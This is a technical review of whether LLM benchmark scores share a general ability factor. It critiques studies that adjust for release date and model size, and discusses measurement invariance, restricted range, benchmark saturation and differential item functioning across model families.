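Suppose five benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.7 with release date and are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between any two of them is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The first principal component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.49)/5, or 59%, of the total variance, and a single factor, release date, would reproduce all the correlations between the benchmarks.

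Partial correlation measures how strongly two benchmarks are related once date is held constant. If *x* and *y* are the benchmarks and *d* is the date, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot d}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xd}\,r_{yd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xd}^2)(1-r_{yd}^2)}}$$

In the example, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49, so the partial correlation is zero. If the correlation between the two benchmarks were 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.31/0.51, or about 0.61.

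Researchers can get the same result by fitting a trend line to each benchmark and correlating the residuals, which are the differences between the actual scores and the line. If the trend predicts 50 for a model and it scores 56, its residual is 6. Residuals are more flexible than the formula because the trend can be a curve and the residuals can go into a full factor analysis. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses them to compare tests on unfamiliar data after removing the effect of each model's performance on familiar data, since models that do better on familiar data tend to do better everywhere.

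### What remains after removing size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. He used the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of BIG-bench tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The mean rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64.

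For each subtask, Kearns fitted a logistic curve that starts at the level of guessing and rises with the logarithm of the parameter count. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores. When he correlated the residuals, the mean correlation between subtasks fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance.

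That fall understates the role of size, because a partial correlation describes only the variation left after accounting for size. If size explained 30% of the variance on every subtask, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.30 between subtasks, nearly half of the original 0.64. Yet the partial correlation would still be (0.64 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.49, close to what Kearns found.

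Parameter count is also only a rough measure of scale. Two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text, so some of the remaining correlation probably comes from differences in training.

Kearns then fitted models with five factors, the number that parallel analysis suggested for the raw scores. The first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. He points to a similar pattern in the study by Burnell and colleagues, where the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

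His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores:

$$f=w\log n+u\qquad\qquad x'=\Lambda f+e$$

Here *n* is the parameter count, *f* is the list of a model's capabilities, and *w* says how much each capability depends on size. The term *u* allows models of the same size to differ in capability, and *e* is measurement error. The scores *x*′ are on a log-odds scale, adjusted for guessing. Kearns compared versions with and without size, and with and without this change of scale:

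| Scores | Size in the model? | Misfit (RMSEA, lower is better) | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | Not reported |
| Log-odds | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Log-odds | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. But the factor splits in almost the same way in the log-odds version without size, so the change of scale must be causing the split. The factors in these models can also correlate with one another, so a general factor can be missing from the list of factors but still show up in the correlations between them, as in the earlier example of three maths and three language benchmarks.

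The log-odds scale has its own drawback, because it magnifies differences close to guessing. On a two-option subtask, going from 51% to 52% counts about nine times as much as going from 75% to 76%. With 250 questions, the standard error near 50% is about 3 percentage points, so the scale magnifies a lot of noise among weak models.

Including model size improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity. Size therefore helps to predict scores, but a model in which size contributes to a single general ability could show the same improvement.

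In the structured model, the three capabilities begin to rise at different model sizes. The first begins to rise at small sizes and is strongest on tasks such as counting objects. The second rises at larger sizes and matters most for tasks such as detecting sarcasm. The third, which involves keeping track of several steps, appears mainly in the largest models and rises most steeply. This could mean that three abilities develop one after another, or that the subtasks measure one ability at three levels of difficulty.

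Kearns also tested how well the capabilities predicted new results. He left out each subtask in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of scores on the missing subtask to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for a principal-components model, and 3.561 for parameter count alone. His model beat the principal-components model on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of that difference came from a single subtask. Comparing the two models subtask by subtask, which suits the design better, gives a p-value of about 0.18 from his published errors. The much larger error for parameter count alone is evidence against his broader claim, because it suggests that the other 18 scores contain a good deal of information about a model besides its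 size.

### What remains after removing release date

Developers don't publish parameter counts for most frontier models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead of model size. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

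Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. GDPval compares the quality of professional work products, Terminal-Bench sets command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test agents that use tools to serve a simulated customer. Zhu fixed four hypotheses in advance, one with two parts, to test whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
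|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and more than of any other factor | 50.5%, the most of the three factors | Yes |
| Removing date weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, to 59.6% | No |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after date adjustment | It keeps only one factor | No |
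| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most economic benchmarks gain | Gain of 0.037, interval 0.019 to 0.055; three clear gains out of four | Yes, with linear methods |

Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard data, according to file records from Zhu's own working environment. These records are weaker evidence than a public registration, but Zhu reports the failed hypotheses as failures.

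The fall of 14.9 points missed the threshold by 0.1 points, but this matters much less than its 95% interval of −5.3 to 32.7. The data are compatible with no fall and with a fall twice as large as the threshold. With one row per model, which left 89 models, the fall was 24.1 points. Zhu chose the threshold partly because of a misreading of Kearns, in which a correction for size had lowered the first factor's share from 72% to 41%. Zhu acknowledges the mistake but kept the threshold.

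The first factor's share of the common variance is also a poor measure of how much date explains. A single factor always accounts for 100% of the common variance, so Zhu had to calculate the share from a three-factor solution, although parallel analysis supported only one factor. The share also depends only on the first factor's size relative to the other two. If adjusting for date reduced the first factor's variance from 8 to 4 and the combined variance of the other two from 2 to 1, the share would stay at 80% even though the first factor had lost half its variance.

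This may explain why, among 58 models with known training compute, removing date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. Two predictors can't remove less variance than one of them alone, so also removing compute must have changed the balance between the factors.

The mean correlation is a more direct measure. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that removing a linear time trend lowered it only from 0.82 to 0.71 in a smaller battery.

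When Zhu forced the date-adjusted scores into three factors, one resembled an economic factor. All four economic benchmarks had loadings of at least 0.50 on it. But so did a harder version of Terminal-Bench (0.82), which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and a test of broad knowledge (0.69). The three factors were also strongly correlated, with two of the correlations at 0.67 and 0.72. If the factor is real, it probably has more to do with how models carry out long tasks than with economic value.

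### How both of Zhu's verdicts can be right

For the prediction test, Zhu removed one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors for each group of held-out models so that those models' scores could not influence them. With ridge regression, a linear method that limits the size of the weights, the average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores and the three factors explained 81%.

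A small example shows how this can happen when parallel analysis finds only one factor. Suppose all twelve benchmarks correlate at 0.75, except that the four economic ones correlate at 0.85 with each other. The largest eigenvalue is about 9.4 and the second is 0.45. In Zhu's sample, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to stand out from random data, so parallel analysis would not count this one. Yet the economic benchmarks do share something extra. The average of the other eleven benchmarks would explain 78% of the variance on an economic benchmark, while two averages, one of the other three economic benchmarks and one of the eight non-economic ones, would explain 81%.

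However, the prediction result doesn't prove that this is what happened. The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, and the improvement was slightly larger than it was for the economic benchmarks, so the gain isn't specific to economic work. Part of it could come from better weighting, since an average gives every benchmark equal weight. A stricter test would compare the three factors with scores from a well-fitted one-factor model.

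The result also depends on the prediction method. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks less accurately than the average did. One possible reason is that the trees had too little data, since they were less accurate than ridge regression even with the average alone. Another is that the relationship between some benchmarks is curved, because weak models all score near zero on the hardest ones. A linear method such as ridge regression can use several factors to approximate a curve that a tree can fit with one index. Repeating the test on log-odds scores, or giving ridge regression the average and its square, would help show whether the extra factors represent extra abilities.

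### Does adjustment remove an artefact or real progress?

Adjusting for release date removes any effect of newer models having seen more leaked test questions, but it also removes the effects of better data, algorithms and training. Zhu says explicitly that the adjustment doesn't treat time as noise. In an extreme case where one real ability determined every score and rose by the same amount each month, the adjustment would remove the general factor and leave only measurement error.

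Controlling for size raises the same problem. A larger network may score higher because it has greater ability. Removing the effect of size would then remove some of the ability the researcher wants to measure. A factor can correlate strongly with size without being size, just as children's reading ability correlates with age without being age.

Adjusted scores are best for comparing similar models. For example, a company choosing between two models released in the same month may want to know whether the one that is better at coding is likely to be better at other work. Unadjusted scores are better for studying whether AI ability has risen suddenly, because adjusting for release date removes the trend over time that such a study needs to measure.

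A sudden rise can also make the adjusted correlations misleading. Zhu and Krakauer both removed a straight-line trend. Suppose the scores on two benchmarks depend only on whether a model came out before or after a breakthrough halfway through the period, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with that step. If releases are evenly spaced, each benchmark has a correlation of about 0.69 with date, and the partial correlation between the two is about 0.31, even though they share only the timing of the breakthrough. Fitting a separate trend before and after a suspected break, or comparing only models released close together, would reduce this problem.

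### What could lie behind the remaining correlation

Epoch AI has two explanations, a "deep" world with one underlying ability and a "contingent" world in which developers work on many abilities separately. AI history offers examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text, yet outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks. Developers now spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which could be evidence for the contingent world, but training in those environments might also improve performance on unrelated tasks.

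Controlling for release date doesn't rule out the contingent explanation, because developers differ in resources at any given time. Suppose each benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with a developer's spending, the rest of its variation is random, and spending has a correlation of 0.7 with date. The benchmarks would then correlate at 0.81 with each other and at 0.63 with date. Controlling for date would still leave a partial correlation of about 0.68 between benchmarks. Comparing models within each developer, or controlling for spending, would be a better check, but few developers publish what they spend on a model.

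A third explanation comes from Godfrey Thomson, who challenged Spearman's general factor in 1916. He proposed that every mental test draws on a sample of many small elements, which he called bonds, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, the theory attracted little attention at the time because it was hard to understand.

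Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each benchmark uses 49 of them, chosen at random. Two benchmarks will share about 24 skills, which gives a correlation of about 24/49, or 0.49. The example with release date gave the same correlation, but here there is no trend or general ability. If benchmarks use different fractions of the skills, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂). A single factor would produce the same pattern if each benchmark's loading were √*p*, so factor analysis would report one common factor.

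Thomson's elements resemble the quanta of Michaud and colleagues, who suggest that language models learn many separate skills, or quanta, in order of usefulness. If every model learned them in the same order, the number of skills a model had learned would determine its score on every benchmark. That would create a dominant factor even across benchmarks with no skills in common.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) reviews the objections to Thomson's theory in psychology. Critics say that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the general factor, although narrow tests should sample few elements, and that some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly while some obviously related ones correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues question how robust these findings are.

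Van der Maas and colleagues themselves argue for models that include a fourth explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. In children, for example, a larger vocabulary helps reasoning, and better reasoning helps a child learn words. Each ability *xᵢ* has its own limit *Kᵢ*, and *Mᵢⱼ* is the help it gets from ability *j*. When growth stops, the abilities settle at

$$x_i=K_i+\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}\,x_j$$

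If maths and coding each have a limit of 10 and each gains half of the other's level, both settle at 20. If better maths data then raises the maths limit to 12, maths settles at about 22.7 and coding also rises, to about 21.3. Across many models whose two limits vary equally and independently, maths and coding levels would correlate at 0.8.

Van der Maas and colleagues point out that if all the abilities help one another equally, this model implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. No analysis of finished models' scores could then tell them apart. Psychologists distinguish between a factor that causes the scores and one that only summarises them, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains. Temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers, but an economic index doesn't cause the prices and wages it summarises. A general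 factor causes the scores, as temperature does, if there is one underlying ability. Under the other three explanations, it only summarises them, like an economic index.

Experiments on training could separate them:

| Experiment | One ability | Separate work by developers | Overlapping skills | Mutual help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train copies of a model further on one skill | If the shared ability improves, all benchmarks improve | Only that skill improves | Benchmarks that use the same elements improve | Other skills improve later, as training continues |
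| Test many models on a task no developer prepared for | Generally better models do better | General score predicts little | Depends on how many elements the task shares | Depends on which abilities help with the task |
| Train many runs with the same size and data, changing only the seed | Scores correlate across runs | Scores hardly correlate | Scores correlate most where elements overlap | Correlations start low and grow during training |

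If the first experiment found no improvement on unrelated benchmarks, the result would be hard to interpret, because extra coding practice might teach a model only coding tricks even in the deep world. Finding an improvement would be more informative. The explanations can also be true together. A model might have overlapping skills that help one another, and developers might be working on all of them.

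A sudden rise across a whole battery could happen differently under each explanation. If there is one underlying ability, a single technical advance could raise every score at once. If developers must work on each ability separately, many projects would have to succeed at about the same time. If abilities help one another, they could all grow rapidly without a single advance or many simultaneous successes. In the example with two abilities, both settle at 20 when each gains half of the other's level, at 50 when the fraction is 0.8, and at 100 when it is 0.9. A modest increase in how much abilities help one another could therefore raise all of them greatly.

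## Checking whether the factor stays the same as models improve

A sudden rise in a common factor shows a sudden rise in ability only if the factor reflects the same ability before and after the rise. Suppose a battery mainly rewarded factual recall among older models and mainly rewards multi-step reasoning among newer ones. A graph of factor scores would then show two different quantities as one line. Psychologists face this problem when they give one questionnaire to different age groups or countries. They call the necessary condition measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same factor in the same way in every group.

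*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that ordinary factor analysis assumes the same loadings for all respondents (invariance), even though models with different architectures and training data may handle the same question differently.

### The three steps of the test

To compare groups of models, researchers add an intercept to the common-factor model and let each group *g* have its own values:

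$$x=\nu_g+\Lambda_g f+e$$

The intercepts *ν* are the expected scores of a model whose factor value is zero. Researchers then test three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

| Step | What must be equal in all groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern (configural invariance) | Which benchmarks depend on which factors | Only the general structure |
| Equal loadings (metric invariance) | The points each benchmark gains per unit of the factor | How widely each group varies on the factor |
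| Equal intercepts (scalar invariance) | The expected score at a given factor value | The average level of each group |

Suppose that among older models the score on a benchmark is 40 + 10 × ability, so a score of 60 means an ability of 2. If the loading rises from 10 to 20 among newer models, a score of 60 means an ability of only 1, and the old formula gives twice the real level. The same error occurs if the loading stays at 10 but the intercept rises from 40 to 50 because developers have trained on similar questions.

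Measuring a trend over time means comparing the averages of successive groups, which requires all three conditions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the same standard to comparisons between model architectures.

Researchers fit the three versions in turn and check how much the fit worsens at each step. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) did this with questionnaire answers from language models simulating men and women. The comparative fit index was 0.954 with the same pattern, 0.953 with equal loadings and 0.932 with equal intercepts. Under a common rule, a version fails if the index falls by more than 0.01, so equal loadings passed and equal intercepts did not.

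The test can detect only uneven changes. If leaked questions raised every benchmark by as much as one extra unit of ability would, the newer models would look one unit more able, and we couldn't detect the mistake from the scores.

Many studies of language models report only correlations, which contain no information about intercepts. Researchers can still compare the loadings from two analyses, *a* and *b*, with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

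$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2\,\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional, and by convention 0.95 or more means the factors are equivalent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used it to check five personality-like factors. The factors found after averaging each model's repeated answers had coefficients of 0.990 to 0.994 with the original factors.

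The threshold of 0.95 is lenient for a general factor, because all its loadings are positive. Suppose five benchmarks each have a loading of 0.9 among older models, and one of the loadings falls to 0.4 among newer ones. The factor's share of the variance on that benchmark drops from 81% to 16%, yet the coefficient is still 0.97. Researchers should therefore report each benchmark's loading as well as the coefficient.

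### Krakauer's evidence that the general factor weakened

Krakauer has made the most direct attempt to follow a general factor over time, and he calls the first principal component G. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models from seven organisations, released between February 2019 and the end of 2025. He reports that 42% of the possible scores are available, but his count of 246 out of 546 is 45%. Because of the gaps, most of his analyses use either four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH's competition problems and HumanEval's programming tasks) or those four plus GPQA Diamond. Only 22 models have all four scores, and 19 have all five.

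He divided the models into four periods and analysed the four-benchmark battery in each:

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

With GPQA Diamond included, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. Krakauer attributes the peak to all laboratories following the same approach, larger models and more data, which raised every ability together. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as laboratories began to build models for long chains of reasoning, coding and tool use.

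The figure for the last period is very weak evidence, because unrelated scores from four models on four benchmarks would typically give a first-component share of about 60%. The second eigenvalue Krakauer reports for this period, 1.88, is also too high. The four eigenvalues must add up to 4, and a 64% share takes 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44. Krakauer says that four models cannot confirm a second factor, and he found none in the seven analyses that had enough models for a parallel analysis.

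The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on one group of eight models and another of seven. With groups this small, a difference as large as that between correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 would arise by chance about 40% of the time for a single pair of benchmarks. Averaging six pairs reduces this uncertainty only a little, because all the pairs come from the same models.

Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the share at each step. On the same four benchmarks, the share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. He argues that the early models dominate this expanding window and hide the later decline.

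Krakauer's change-point test uses the same expanding window. It adds up the deviations of the share from its average and compares the largest running total with those from 10,000 random reorderings. The test put a break in early 2024 (p = 0.004), and the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second gave a stronger result at the same date (p < 0.001). But each window contains all the models of the previous one, so neighbouring values are necessarily similar. The running share of heads from a fair coin also shows long drifts, and shuffling the list of shares destroys them, so the original order looks exceptional even though the coin never changed. Krakauer acknowledges the overlap, which means his p-values are not reliable evidence of a break.

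### Rotation and the groups beneath the factor

Krakauer's most consequential result, in his view, is a change in the direction of the first component, which he calls the "Great Rotation". Adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark battery turns the component by 6.4 degrees, compared with 1 to 3 degrees at most other steps. He interprets this as a change in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent.

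The congruence coefficient is the cosine of this angle, so 6.4 degrees gives 0.994. The conventional threshold of 0.95 corresponds to about 18 degrees. By that standard the factor hardly moved, and one model, DeepSeek V3, caused the movement. Removing it from the full set turns the component by 5.6 degrees, while removing GPT-4 turns it by 3.4. In the four-benchmark battery, no step exceeds 0.57 degrees.

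He also reports that HumanEval's weight on the first component dropped from 0.54 in mid-2024 to 0.20. The lower figure comes from a different battery, with six benchmarks and only nine models, so comparing the two figures can't show a change over time.

His claim that the five-benchmark battery gained dimensions has a similar weakness. He measures the effective number of dimensions as one divided by the sum of the squared component shares, and reports a rise from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. With a first-component share of 90%, this number can't exceed 1/0.81, or about 1.23, which is the value he gives elsewhere for all 19 models.

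Krakauer then removed the first component and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA Diamond formed one group, with a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval formed another, at 0.53. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, including −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others.

Most of that negative correlation comes from subtracting the first component. This component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities with equal variances that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found.

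The two groups have better support, because they also appear when he removes a straight-line time trend from the scores and keeps the first component. GSM8K and HumanEval then correlate at 0.90, MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at only 0.47. However, MATH and GPQA Diamond are also the harder pair, so the split may reflect difficulty instead of separate abilities. The groups were also unstable. The correlation between the remainders of MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, with seven models in each period.

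After Krakauer removed the time trend, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance on the five benchmarks, down from 90%. All ten correlations remained positive, and parallel analysis supported keeping one factor. The 77% share equals the one for mid-2024, but this is little evidence of a connection because a share based on seven models could easily be off by ten points. Krakauer nonetheless thinks the match is no coincidence. The adjusted figure is better evidence that a strong general factor remained than that it weakened.

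### Restricted range

Even a reliable fall in correlations could have a simpler cause than specialisation. Height correlates with basketball success in the general population, but much less among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the full population has a correlation of *r*, and a selected group has only a fraction *u* of the original spread (standard deviation) on one of the two tests, the correlation in that group is

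$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.5, this gives 0.45/0.63, or about 0.72. Halving the spread on one test therefore lowers a correlation of 0.9 by almost exactly as much as the average fell between Krakauer's second and third periods.

When models become more alike in general ability, the spread shrinks on every benchmark at once. Suppose four benchmarks correlate at 0.9 because of one common factor, and only the spread of that factor changes:

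| Spread of general ability | Correlation between benchmarks | First-component share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 93% |
| Three quarters | 0.84 | 88% |
| Half | 0.69 | 77% |
| One third | 0.50 | 63% |

In this example, the benchmarks measure the same ability in the same way throughout. The standardised loadings fall because they are relative to the total spread of the scores, but the unstandardised loadings, which are the number of points gained per unit of ability, don't change. The three-step test uses the unstandardised loadings, so it can distinguish a restricted range from a real change in the factor.

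To reproduce the shares of 92%, 80% and 64%, the spread of ability would have to shrink to about 55% of its original size and then to about 35%. Some shrinkage is likely, because the second period lasted 13 months and the third only six, and scores on MATH rose by 34 points a year in the full data. The average score on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between those periods, which left less room for differences at the top. Krakauer argues that time trends cannot explain a fall within such short periods, but the second period was twice as long as the third. He also didn't adjust for the spread of scores in each period.

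The factor does not collapse in a later and larger sample. In Zhu's snapshot of July 2026, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, and the mean rank correlation was 0.79, far above the 0.43 for Krakauer's last four models. These figures don't prove that the factor stayed as strong as in 2023, because the snapshot mixes strong and weak models of different dates, and a wider range of ability raises correlations.

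### Saturated and replaced benchmarks

Saturation also restricts the range. When the best models all score near the ceiling of a benchmark, the real differences between them can become smaller than the error in their scores. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the true scores of a group of new models also have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, half of the observed variance is noise. Even if those true scores correlated perfectly with scores on an error-free benchmark, the observed correlation would be about 0.71.

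The ceiling can be below 100% because some questions have wrong answer keys. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) shows a ceiling effect in two model families, LLaMA and a set of Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Combined scores on 20 benchmarks flattened for the largest models, but ability estimates that accounted for the demands of each question still showed differences between them. Those estimates also showed smaller gains between the two largest models in each family, so the ceiling does not fully explain the flattening.

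Saturation can also make progress look uneven. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compared six Gemini models on a set of cognitive subtests. Scores on the semantic knowledge subtest were already near the ceiling, so they could rise only slightly even if later models had improved greatly.

Zhu cites a review by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, with older benchmarks more likely to be. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, and Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, describe an increase in benchmarks that is as rapid as the rise of the models. As a result, old and new models often have few scores in common. In Krakauer's matrix, 77% of models have a score on MMLU but only 21% have one on the newer SWE-bench Verified. Later models often lack scores on older tests such as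 HellaSwag.

If a factor changes when newer models are tested on a new battery, researchers can't tell whether the models or the battery caused the change. A new benchmark may add a skill that the old battery never measured, or it may separate strong models that all scored near the maximum on the old one. Separating these causes requires models that were tested on both batteries. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) used 168 models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 215 from the second. These included 285 distinct models, so 98 appeared in both versions and could link them.

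Those 98 models may not be typical, since people choose which ones to test again. The paper notes that such gaps in testing are not random and leaves a method for handling them to future work.

### Do abilities separate as models improve?

Krakauer's interpretation resembles the differentiation hypothesis in psychology, which goes back to Spearman. It holds that abilities become more distinct as general ability rises, so test scores should correlate less among more able people. The same could plausibly happen with language models. A weak model that misreads questions or ignores the answer format will do badly on every test. Once a model has mastered those basics, its scores depend more on which skills its developers chose to train.

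Differentiation and restricted range can lower correlations by the same amount, but differentiation widens the spread of raw scores while restricted range narrows it. Suppose the common factor contributes 0.9 to each benchmark's variance and everything else contributes 0.1, for a correlation of 0.9. Halving the standard deviation of general ability cuts the first part to 0.225, and the correlation falls to 0.225/0.325, or 0.69. If differentiation instead raises the second part from 0.1 to 0.4, the correlation falls to 0.9/1.3, which is also 0.69. The total variance falls by two thirds in the first case and rises by 30% in the second. Reporting each benchmark's standard deviation in each period alongside a falling correlation would therefore help distinguish the two explanations, provided that none of the benchmarks is saturated.

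*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) used rankings of over 80 models on 37 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks clustered into human-like categories of ability, and whether those clusters changed with model size. Some categories fitted models below 10 billion parameters, and some appeared or dissolved as size increased. The sample had too few large models for stable results above 20 billion parameters, where differentiation should be clearest.

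Hardy and colleagues analyzed many more models, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, but didn't test invariance. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52. The effect on the other five specific factors was between −0.08 and 0.13. So a larger model tends to score higher on MMLU-Pro than a smaller one with the same general ability. If someone used only a general factor, this difference would act as an unequal intercept and make larger models look more able on other tasks than they are.

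Work from 2026 on "jaggedness", the unevenness of a model's abilities, asks a different question. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose to measure a model's result on each task in standard deviations above or below a human average. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those results across tasks. In a two-task illustration, the index fell from one Gemini model to the next:

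| Model | Maths (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model improved on both tasks, but more on its weaker one, so its profile became smoother. Test ceilings also contributed to this result, since the older model already solved 13.2 of the 15 maths problems on average. A perfect score would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in maths and 1.57 above it on the visual test. A model with full marks on both would therefore have an index of about 0.47, however uneven its abilities were beyond the range of the tests.

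Models can have jagged profiles, with more ability in some areas than others, and still show a strong general factor. If every model were two units better at maths than at visual reasoning, they would all be equally jagged, but the two scores would correlate perfectly. Factor analysis detects unevenness only when it differs between models. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other kinds of unevenness from earlier studies, including larger models that do worse on some benchmarks and models that become less accurate when they use more reasoning steps. Those reversals would affect a factor analysis only if they changed how models rank against one another.

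Models with almost equal total scores can still have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) studied 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard. Two models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Such differences exist alongside a strong general factor, but a single set of models can't show whether the differences have grown.

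### Tests across groups of models

Some recent studies test invariance one question at a time. They look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when models from two groups have equal ability but different chances of answering a question correctly. The most thorough example is *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), which compares five families of open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark.

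They first estimated each model's abilities without using the family labels, then measured how much better or worse than expected each family did on each question. To guard against chance, they split the people and organisations who uploaded the models into two halves. They used one half to find the questions with the smallest family effects, then rescored the other half's models on only those questions.

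The family effects were real, since 32% to 39% of the fifth of questions with the largest effects in one half were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. The overall rankings still barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed. But the effects mattered when scores were close. On four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other changed places, compared with only 11% to 25% when the same number of questions was selected at random. The fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, showed no such excess.

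No family gained on every benchmark, so these effects partly cancel out in a battery. That is mildly reassuring for large differences between families, but it provides little evidence about change over time. Zheng and Yang also allowed for many dimensions of ability, up to 128 on BIG-Bench Hard, so they did not test whether one general factor has the same loadings in each family.

Closed models are harder to study because there are fewer of them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, planned a question-level comparison between developers, but only OpenAI (21 models) and Anthropic (11) had enough models for a stable analysis. Zheng and Yang also cite a Stanford course project by Keao Xu on whether question properties stay stable across model generations, but by their account it has no check on held-out models.

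No study has yet adequately tested all three steps on a broad battery across model generations, or between reasoning and non-reasoning models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues against assuming invariance even on MMLU, because developers fine-tune models to different degrees and on different data.

The missing test would compare reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same months, with at least 100 in each group and only one version of each base model. Both groups would be tested on the same benchmarks under the same conditions, and neither would score near chance or the ceiling. Researchers would convert the scores to log-odds, keep the original spread in each group and fit the three steps in order. Equal loadings with a smaller spread of ability would point to restricted range. Lower loadings on some benchmarks would mean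 the factor itself had changed. If only one or two intercepts differed, researchers could let those vary between groups and estimate the trend from the rest of the battery.

Finding 100 separate base models for each group may be impossible at the frontier. Many developers now offer the same model with reasoning switched on or off, which allows a paired comparison with far fewer models. Testing each model in both settings would hold its size, developer and pre-training constant, but it would show only the effect of reasoning at the time of use, not the effect of the training that developed that reasoning.

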